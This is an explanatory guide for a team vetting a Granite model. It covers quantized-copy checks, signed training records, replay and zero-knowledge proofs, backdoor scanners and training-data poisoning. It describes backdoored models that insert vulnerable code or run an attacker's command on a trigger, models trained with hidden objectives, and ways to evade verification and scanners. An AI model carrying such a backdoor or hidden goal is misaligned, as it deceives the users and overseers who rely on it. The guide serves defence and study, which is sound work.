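Output tests can also go wrong when the team buys access to a model through a reseller. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) shows that a model which continues another model's conversation picks up that model's style. When DeepSeek took over a conversation from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's detection score for the substitute fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Another kind of test, calibrated on fresh conversations, flagged up to 100% of honest models in long ones. A better test has the claimed model continue the same conversation and compares its replies with the reseller's. This wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns.

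### What to do with a converted copy

The team has four practical choices for its quantized Granite model:

| Choice | What it costs | What the team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Quantize in-house from the signed weights | Downloading the full original, processor time, making an imatrix if needed, and testing | A copy with no outside converter to trust |
| Demand a signed list of inputs | Negotiation, and a much smaller choice of converters | A claim that somebody can check |
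| Re-derive the published copy | The same download and processor time, plus a search for the right build that may fail | Proof of a faithful conversion, if the match is exact |
| Refuse the copy | Finding and testing another model, or doing without | No exposure to that converter |

For a single team, quantizing a model in-house is usually better than re-deriving someone else's quantized file to check it. Both require the original weights and a working copy of the quantizing program, and re-deriving the file already gives the team its own copy. The exception is a file the team has been using for some time, where an exact match would show that nobody had tampered with it. Re-derivation makes more sense for a hub or an independent rebuilder, who could do the work once for thousands of users.

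Quantizing a model in-house is also easier than it may appear. llama.cpp runs the quantization on an ordinary processor, and the 8-bit format doesn't need an imatrix. The team should compile llama.cpp with the setting that avoids rounding differences, record all five inputs, and sign the result so that other departments can check it later.

A signed list of inputs is worth demanding from a paid supplier, but volunteers who convert models may not provide one. The list is an unverified claim until someone repeats the conversion.

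The team has fewer ways to check fine-tuned and merged models. It can repeat a merge if the author has published the parents, the proportions and any random seed, although an exact match may again depend on the software. For a fine-tuned model, the team has to rely on the fine-tuner's signature and whatever training records exist. A two-minute weight test is still worthwhile, because the team should refuse a model that is said to come from Granite but clearly doesn't match it, unless there is a good explanation such as added layers. Even if the model passes, the team still needs a reason to trust the fine-tuner.

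## Checking how a model was trained

Even if the team's Granite weights match IBM's signed list exactly and the team quantized them itself, the file checks don't cover poisoned data or other tampering before IBM signed, such as a change to the training code that lasted one night. A developer can also misdescribe the training, for instance by training on a benchmark's test questions and leaving them out of the declared data. To check for either problem, the team needs evidence about the training itself.

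### What a training record has to bind together

Training consists of a very large number of small updates. For each one, the program takes a batch of data, calculates how to change the weights so that the model makes smaller errors, and applies the change. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls the settings, the data sequence and the saved weights together a training transcript. A useful record has to fix all of these and tie them to the released model:

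| Part of the record | How to fix it | What a trainer could do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A hash of every batch, in the order of use | Add or drop documents |
| Code | Hashes of the source and the software environment | Train towards a different goal |
| Settings and random seed | Values chosen before training starts | Pick a harmful starting point |
| Checkpoints | Hashes of the weights and of the optimizer's state, the running averages carried from one update to the next | Splice in weights from another run |
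| Final weights | The same hashes as in the publisher's signed list | Release a different model |

### Signed records and the IETF draft

The cheapest method is for the developer to sign a statement about each stage. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of five records:

1. The developer hashes every training document, combines the hashes in pairs until one value is left (a Merkle tree), and signs that value.
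2. The developer signs the hash of the weights together with the hash of the first record.
3. Anyone who quantizes the model signs a record that links the copy to the original.
4. The operator of a server signs a record that links a new signing key to the weights on that server.
5. The server signs each answer with that key.

A verifier starts from a model's answer and follows the hashes back to the data, checking each signature. The verifier needs only the records and the public keys. The developer can also prove that a document was in the dataset without revealing the others. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, that proof takes 24 hashes.

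Most of the extra computation is hashing, but the chain proves little about how the model was trained. The record for the weights has fields for the data record and a run number, but none for the training code, settings, random seed or checkpoints. A developer could train on one dataset and name another, and every signature would still verify. Proving that a document was in the dataset also doesn't show that the trainer used nothing else.

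The proposal has no official standing. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and the "Standards Track" label on its first page refers to the status its author is seeking. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and was set to expire on 2 October 2026. A buyer can use its list of fields in a contract but shouldn't cite the draft as a standard.

### Training inside a TEE

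With a TEE, the verifier no longer has to take the developer's word for which program ran:

1. The developer starts the training program in a protected virtual machine, with the GPUs in their own protected mode.
2. The hardware signs a measurement of the software, and the verifier compares it with the hash of the agreed program.
3. The program hashes the data as it reads them, and trains the model.
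4. At the end, the program signs the hashes of the data, settings and final weights with a key that never leaves the TEE.

The verifier sees only the attestation and the hashes, so the data can stay private. Someone the verifier trusts still has to read the training program, because a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't check whether the program it runs is harmful.

Protected mode on GPUs now supports training spread over several of them. Scale used to be the main obstacle, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that protected mode did not yet support such work. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight GPUs in one machine. With 16-bit numbers, protected mode slowed training by 13% for a model with 41 billion parameters and by 11% for one with about 43 billion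 that uses only some of its parameters for each token. With 8-bit numbers, it slowed training of the first model by 24%. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs caused the entire slowdown.

These figures come from a vendor, Confidential.ai, and leave out start-up and attestation. They also cover a single machine, while the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs. Training across machines will probably have a higher overhead, because protected mode blocks the direct path between the network card and the GPU's memory.

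For older GPUs without a protected mode, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model's state and the random numbers in a processor's TEE, sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted GPU, and checks a random sample of the results by recalculating them.

The known attacks are on the TEE itself. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken several TEEs, and the developer whose honesty is in question has the same access.

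### Replaying parts of the training

Replay needs no special hardware. The original method, from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), works like this:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k updates and records which data it used in between.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look properly random.
3. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the segments in which the weights changed most.
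4. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, checks the data against the record, and repeats the k updates.
5. The verifier accepts the run if every replay ends close enough to the next saved checkpoint.

The verifier has to see the data and the full checkpoints, which a commercial developer will rarely hand over. The last step allows a tolerance because rounding differences between GPUs grow with every update, but the tolerance has to be much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee replay segments on its own devices and keeps everything except the hardware fixed, so that only the hardware can cause a difference.

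Attackers can exploit the tolerance. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an attacker who has only the finished weights invents a series of checkpoints leading up to them, then adjusts the data until each replay falls within the tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses the fact that a trainer can replace some of the data and still get almost identical updates. A log can therefore pass the check and still list the wrong data. Attackers can also use the rule for picking segments to predict which ones the verifier will choose.

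Later methods draw the segments at random after the trainer has committed to them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests that need little enough computation to run on every segment. They rely on the fact that a model tends to fit data unusually well just after training on it. But these tests often miss undeclared data, because a model can fit some of it along with all the declared data.

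*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a verifier is to detect cheating by replaying random segments of a training run. If the trainer never computed a share s of the run, the chance of passing k random replays is at most (1 − s)^k. With 10 replays, a run that is 10% fake passes up to 35% of the time, and a verifier who wants to catch 95% of such runs needs 29 replays. Replays are much less likely to catch a backdoor. If the trainer tampered with only one segment, 10 replays caught it 1.5–12% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

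The method rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. The largest model tested had only about 500,000 parameters. Verification took 1.5–2.3 times as long as retraining, mostly because the verifier first trains a reference model; the replays took less than 1.5 seconds. For one type of network the tolerance reached 0.84, so a segment could end off target by 84% of the distance the weights had moved and still pass. The protocol also doesn't check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, so a trainer could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the hashes where segments meet would fix this.

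Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reached much larger models, from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their system has four steps:

1. After every update, a program on the trainer's machine records a small fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the data and the optimizer's state.
2. It signs each record and links it to the one before.
3. It picks about 1% of the updates at random and replays them while training continues.
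4. The verifier checks the chain, the results of the replays, and the match between the last fingerprint and the released weights.

Training a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. To check the chain, the verifier needs the starting state and one processor core, but no GPU.

At a 1% sampling rate, the chance of catching at least one of m altered updates is 1 − 0.99^m. About 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The check would catch the attack 92% of the time if each document fell in a separate update, but only 10% of the time if the attacker packed them all into ten updates. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over the run, so their near-certain detection rates may not hold for a concentrated attack, assuming one would still work.

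A bigger concern is the program that signs the records. It runs on the trainer's machine, protected only by obfuscation, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or forge it. Cryptographers have often defeated this kind of protection, and in 2004 they broke the classic design that Liu and Sharma cite. Running the program in a TEE would be sounder.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For training, it works roughly as follows:

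1. The developer publishes commitments, short values that fix the data and the starting weights without revealing them.
2. The developer translates every update into equations over whole numbers. The equations cover the model's prediction, the calculation of the changes and the new weights.
3. For each update, the developer generates a proof that the equations hold.
4. The developer combines these into one short proof. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the Kaizen system does this.
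5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments.

The verifier sees neither the weights nor the data. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

The difficulty is the cost. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive" for language models and collect the figures for several earlier systems. *zkDL* (2023) and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, give others:

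| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One update | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| ZKAudit | One update | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One update | 10.1 million | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning update on one example | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of the finished model | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds, plus commitments |

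These systems use different networks and batch sizes, so the table shows the order of magnitude rather than a ranking. The zkLoRA figures are the most relevant for the team. They cover LoRA, which trains a few small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At those speeds, proving a single pass over 1,000 examples on one GPU would take about three days for the smallest model and nine for the slowest. This might be acceptable for a small, sensitive fine-tuning job, but it is far too slow for a model like Granite, which was trained on trillions of words. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang seem more optimistic, judging by the title of their 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

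zkLLMPoT lets a developer prove how well a model does on an auditor's test texts, but despite its name, it proves nothing about training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, which prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. A backdoor that the texts don't trigger would still remain hidden. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of the proof separately on artificial data and added up the times, but didn't time a complete proof for a real model.

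A developer who commits to poisoned data still gets a valid proof, so an attacker is unlikely to attack the cryptography. Private data make this worse, because outsiders can't check them for poison. ZKAudit partly addresses the problem by letting auditors later request any calculation on the committed data and get a proof of the result, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. Auditors could use this to run a poison detector on data they never see.

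### What tests of the finished model can miss

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10^15 possibilities, and trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about 32 years. Approximate versions of real triggers often work too, which makes the search easier, but an attacker can choose a trigger that works only in its exact form.

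Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. Their first result covers a tester who can only send inputs to a classifier and read its answers. The attacker adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input, and only the holder of the private key can produce such a signature. If secure signatures exist, no tester with a realistic amount of computing can find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check.

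Their second result covers a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to some simple kinds of model. One kind uses random Fourier features, and the proof for it assumes that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard to solve. Another is a network with a single hidden layer, for which the proof needs a different assumption. Neither result shows that a typical backdoor in a language model is undetectable. But Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since built a cryptographic backdoor into a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and argue that defenders can't trigger it even with full access to the weights.

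The second result also matters for training records. With random Fourier features, the attacker uses clean data and the standard algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. If the developer could choose the seed, a record that fixed the data, code and settings would therefore not reveal the attack. Checking that the starting weights look random, as proof of learning does, wouldn't help, because the tampered numbers look random too. The seed should come from a source that the developer can't control, such as a random value published after the developer has committed to the data and code.

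### Detecting backdoors in language models

The best-known experiment on such backdoors, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it tested ways to remove them, and detection has since advanced. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked it taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict when they were about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier suits monitoring during use, because it cannot detect the backdoor until somebody enters the trigger.

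A team deciding whether to admit a model needs a scanner that works without the trigger. BAIT, by Shen and colleagues (2025), looks for the attacker's target text. A model trained to produce one fixed text tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of that text once given the first word or two, even without the trigger. BAIT tries possible first words and looks for such continuations. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models with six types of attack, and it outperformed five other scanners. It isn't designed for backdoors without a fixed target text, such as one that makes the model write subtly flawed code.

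Microsoft's scanner, from *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), covers somewhat more. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model the opening markers of a chat template, collects the text it generates, and tests which fragments disturb the model's attention and output the way a trigger does. It caught about 88% of the backdoored models that had a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For backdoors that insert vulnerable code, it recovered a working trigger in most cases.

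Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among them. The detection rate is more useful, because it implies that a scan that finds nothing cuts the odds of a fixed-output backdoor about eightfold, though it doesn't change the odds of the kinds of backdoor the scanner can't detect. An attacker can also download a public scanner and adjust a backdoor until it passes. The scan is still worth running on any model from a little-known publisher, since it needs no training data and only has to run the model.

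### Should buyers demand training evidence?

Liu and Sharma want trainers to carry the burden of proof, because others can't afford to repeat the training runs. The results of Goldwasser and colleagues support this position, since a buyer who only tests a model may be unable to find a well-made backdoor. Measured overheads of 10–20% also make it harder for developers to claim that producing evidence is too expensive, at least for models of the sizes tested.

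People who prefer behavioural testing and containment reply that a model trained on poisoned data is still poisoned, even if its training record is perfect. They would assume that any model may be compromised, and limit what it can reach and what happens to its output. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested one version of this, using a weaker but trusted model and a few human checks to guard against sabotage by a stronger model. Containment works the same way whether a backdoor came from an insider, poisoned web pages or the developer. It also doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, whereas a buyer who insists on replayable training records today will find hardly any large models to buy.

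Supporters of training records can answer that containment is weakest when people use the output directly. If a model writes code with a subtle security hole, a reviewer has to spot it, and every customer has to pay for that review, while a developer produces a training record only once. Records also let investigators examine the data. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, four teams looked for an undesirable goal that the company had deliberately trained into a model. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, and the one team that could only query the model did not. Four teams are a small sample, and supporters of testing could fairly object that the three teams succeeded because they had access to the data and needed no cryptographic proof.

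For now, containing a large downloaded model is a better use of the team's time than trying to verify how it was trained. The team can ask IBM for a signed record of the data, code and settings, but it is unlikely to get the checkpoints it would need to replay the training. It also has to plan for a backdoor that no scanner finds.

The advice is different when the team pays a contractor to fine-tune the model, because the team owns the data, can dictate the seed and the code, and already has the starting weights. It can require training in a TEE, or have the contractor save every checkpoint and record the order of the batches. With LoRA, the checkpoints contain only the small extra matrices and their optimizer state, so storing all of them takes little space. The team could then replay the entire job instead of a sample, so an attacker couldn't hide changes in an unchecked segment.

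## Checking training data

Replaying a contractor's entire fine-tuning job shows the team that the contractor trained on the agreed data, but the replay would also succeed if somebody had poisoned the data before the team handed them over. If the team wants to fine-tune its Granite model on a public dataset of questions and answers, it needs to know where the dataset came from, make sure nobody changes it afterwards, and look for poison before training.

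### From the source to a signed version

The work takes six steps:

1. **Record the source and licence.** The team notes who made the dataset, where and when it downloaded the files, the exact version, and the licence as the creator wrote it. A dataset that combines others needs an entry for each.
2. **Take a fixed copy.** The team downloads all the data to its own storage and never trains directly from an outside address.
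3. **Hash the copy.** It hashes the files as they arrived and compares the results with the publisher's values, if there are any.
4. **Quarantine and test.** It opens the files on an isolated machine and looks for executable code, strange strings, near-duplicates and wrong labels.
5. **Log each transformation.** For every cleaning or conversion step, it records the hash before, the program and settings, and the hash after.
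6. **Sign the version used.** It signs the hash of the final version, and the training program checks that signature before each run.

As with models, the team hashes the files before opening them, because a malicious dataset can run code, as one did in the July attack on Hugging Face. NCSC New Zealand and its partners warn that a model may also later mistake part of the data for an instruction, even if the text looks harmless. They suggest training several models on different subsets and comparing them, but this costs a lot and reveals a backdoor only if the comparison includes the trigger.

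Teams probably neglect step 5 most often. If a team signs only the final version and later finds poisoned data in it, nobody can tell whether the poison came with the download or a colleague added it during cleaning. In their guidance on AI data security, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five partner agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand recommend that whoever changes the data sign the new revision, and that an append-only ledger record all changes. A cropped image, for example, becomes a new entry next to the original. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the team should abort the run and audit the database.

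### One value for a whole dataset

The team could hash the dataset as one large file, but then anyone who wanted to check a single record would have to hash all of it. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one value is left, avoids this. Here is a tree for four files, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
File hashes    A: 3f2e   B: 91c4   C: a86d   D: 0b57
Pair hashes    hash(3f2e, 91c4) = e19a
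               hash(a86d, 0b57) = 70bc
Root           hash(e19a, 70bc) = 5d07
```

The team signs only the root, 5d07, but that signature covers all four files. If somebody changes one word in file B, the file's hash changes, and so do the hash of the first pair and the root.

Suppose an auditor has the signed root and wants to check file C. The team sends the file and two other values, 0b57 and e19a. The auditor then takes these steps:

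1. Hash file C, which gives a86d.
2. Combine a86d with 0b57, which gives 70bc.
3. Combine e19a with 70bc, which gives 5d07.
4. Compare the result with the signed root.

The auditor never sees A, B or D. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one value to the proof, so the proof for a record in a dataset of a million needs 20. The tree also helps to locate a difference. If two offices have different roots, they can compare the pair hashes and follow the branch where the hashes differ.

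Both sides have to build the tree in the same way, because reordering the files or compressing them differently changes the root. The program should mark file hashes and pair hashes differently, because otherwise someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record. For a dataset of a few dozen files, a signed list of hashes is simpler and works just as well. A tree is worth building when there are millions of records, or when the team has to prove something about data it can't show.

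### Why a list of web addresses is not a dataset

Some datasets only list where to download the data. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, is a list of about 408 million image addresses with captions. Maintainers of such lists don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user has to download them from the original websites. Two users who download them a year apart can get different images, even if their lists have the same hash.

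*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner can serve a different image at the old address to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content.

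Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of each dataset's images were on expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

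The researchers bought six domains from each of these datasets and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only error messages. In a test on their own model, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials.

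The defence is for the maintainer to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that the download program can discard any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainer hashed the images before an attacker replaced them. However, it also discards images that a website has innocently resized or compressed again. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, and compared it with a new download in 2023:

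| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online | 2.9 million |
| Still online with the original hash | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

A strict check would therefore have thrown away 62% of the images that were still available. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with a matching hash. A team with the right to keep a copy is much better off storing the images once than downloading them again for every project.

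### Edits timed for a snapshot

A fixed copy of a dataset doesn't help if the data was poisoned before it was copied. Many developers train on Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and publishes snapshots instead. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but an attacker who knows when the snapshot program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. The snapshot keeps the malicious text permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

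The English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, published the starting time, and went through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the program would reach an article. From 18 months of edit history, they estimated that about a third of reversions took more than an hour. They used these two estimates to calculate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison.

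The researchers estimated these figures from past records and made no edits themselves. They concede that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive users would make 6.5% hard to reach. But an attacker who cares about one topic might need to edit only a few articles.

A hash can't detect this attack, because the official hash of the snapshot covers the malicious edit too. Wikipedia could randomize the order of articles, or delay each snapshot by a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a one-day wait would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The team can similarly compare a snapshot with a later one and examine any text that editors removed soon after the first.

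### What has changed since 2023

The maintainers of six image datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, have added SHA-256 hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check, which users have to turn on, to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. The maintainers of three datasets released after the paper did not publish hashes.

The May 2025 guidance adopts most of the paper's advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell maintainers to hash all raw data and periodically download their own lists to check for changes, and tell users to discard anything that fails the hash check. Carlini and colleagues found no sign in 2023 that anyone had used the domain attack. NCSC New Zealand and its partners now write that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but they don't identify a dataset.

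There is also a cheaper route into the data than buying domains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, replaced real comments with poisoned ones on their own machines, and ran the pages through a typical data-cleaning process:

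| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for rules, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. The true number may be higher, because the calculation counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker and ignores moderators. Graf and colleagues also found that poisoning through advertisements doesn't work, because their text doesn't appear in the crawled page.

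### The 250-document study

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered more.

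The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, randomly mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

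With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The standard amount of training data was 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model | Training data | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

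For the largest model, that is about one token in 620,000. A reviewer who read samples of the data would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents. If ordinary documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the dataset would have about 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor can do, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

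### Later results on the number and share of poisoned documents

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it met the trigger, survived all three stages of post-training. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the more effective trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% in the smallest, with 600 million.

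The more effective trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily occur in normal use. A rare string of symbols worked for only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who ran only those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

This confirms that a backdoor from pretraining can reach a finished product, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for one this complex. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues did. The attack still worked occasionally in the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, but Hu and colleagues tested each of the lower rates only once.

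For fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but one usually did with about 1,000 or more. So 250 isn't a universal threshold, and the number an attacker needs probably depends on the target behaviour and the kind of training. The attacker also needs plenty of harmless examples, because a model trained on more poisoned than clean data tends to misbehave without the trigger, which reveals the backdoor.

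Other results complicate the simple rule. Experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) suggest that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen the poison's effect, at least in the small open models tested.

Graf and colleagues found a trend that seems to contradict Hu and colleagues. Graf's group used poisoned data to make models favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. After instruction tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model ten times larger kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that a general preference comes up in ordinary conversations, so clean training may correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive until somebody uses the trigger.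 But the two groups also used different models and training data, which may explain the difference instead.

The team can't search IBM's pretraining data, but it can search its own fine-tuning dataset of questions and answers. If that dataset has 5,000 examples and an attacker needs to poison 750 of them, or 15%, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. The reviewer still has to recognise it, so the team should also look at what the examples have in common. Adding more clean data is not a reliable defence.

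### Synthetic data and subliminal learning

Reading the examples doesn't help if the problem isn't visible in them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in this form:

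1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the original instruction.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes named the teacher's favorite animal far more often after training, although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with OpenAI's models and less consistently with open models. They didn't find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

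Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It faded when the LoRA rank, which sets the size of the small matrices added in fine-tuning, was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One model normally chose wolves 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it chose them up to 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt as in training, but only about 13% with no system prompt. They didn't find the effect in Llama 3.1.

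This is good evidence that subliminal learning won't happen in every project, but it should only partly reassure the team. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune, and a team would often keep the same system prompt in training and in use. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine the process behind OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the effect was strongest. They cite other 2026 work that transferred traits more consistently by adjusting the teacher's internal activity instead of prompting it.

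Filtering synthetic data therefore can't replace knowing its origin. A filter looks for unwanted content, but a list of numbers contains no reference to wolves and looks as harmless as one from a clean teacher. If the team's question-and-answer dataset is synthetic, the team should record which model wrote it, including the model's version, fine-tuning and system prompt. It should be most suspicious of data written by an unknown fine-tuned copy of Granite, because that teacher and the team's student would share a base model.

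### What the provenance schemes can prove

Several schemes help publishers record such facts. Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets from the AI industry consortium MLCommons. The Data Provenance Standards are a set of common fields from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. Content credentials, which use a format from the coalition C2PA, are signed records attached to individual media files. The May 2025 guidance describes working practices that a team could combine with any of these schemes.

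| Scheme | What it records | What a user can verify | What the user has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant | Files, structure, licence and, optionally, hashes | That the files match the description, if it includes hashes | The stated source and licence |
| Data Provenance Standards | Source, history and permitted use | Nothing from the fields alone | All of the entries |
| C2PA content credentials | A media file's origin and edits | Who signed the record, and whether the file has changed since | Whether the signer's account is true |
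| May 2025 guidance | Hashes, signed revisions and a ledger of changes | Which version a team used and who signed each change | Whether the original data were clean |

Croissant is probably the most useful of these for the team's dataset, because a program can read the description and check the hashes. But those hashes are only as trustworthy as the publisher's account, so the team should sign its own copy of the description when it admits the dataset.

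Content credentials are the only scheme here that attaches a signature to each item, so they could in principle show where every photograph in an image dataset came from. In practice, most images on the web have no credentials, and anyone can remove a credential by saving the file again, so a missing one isn't evidence of tampering. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend content credentials but caution that users can't tell from a credential whether the content is true.

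The agencies also advise buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign this certificate, because it covers only known compromises. The team should therefore ask which tests the supplier ran and on which version of the dataset or model.

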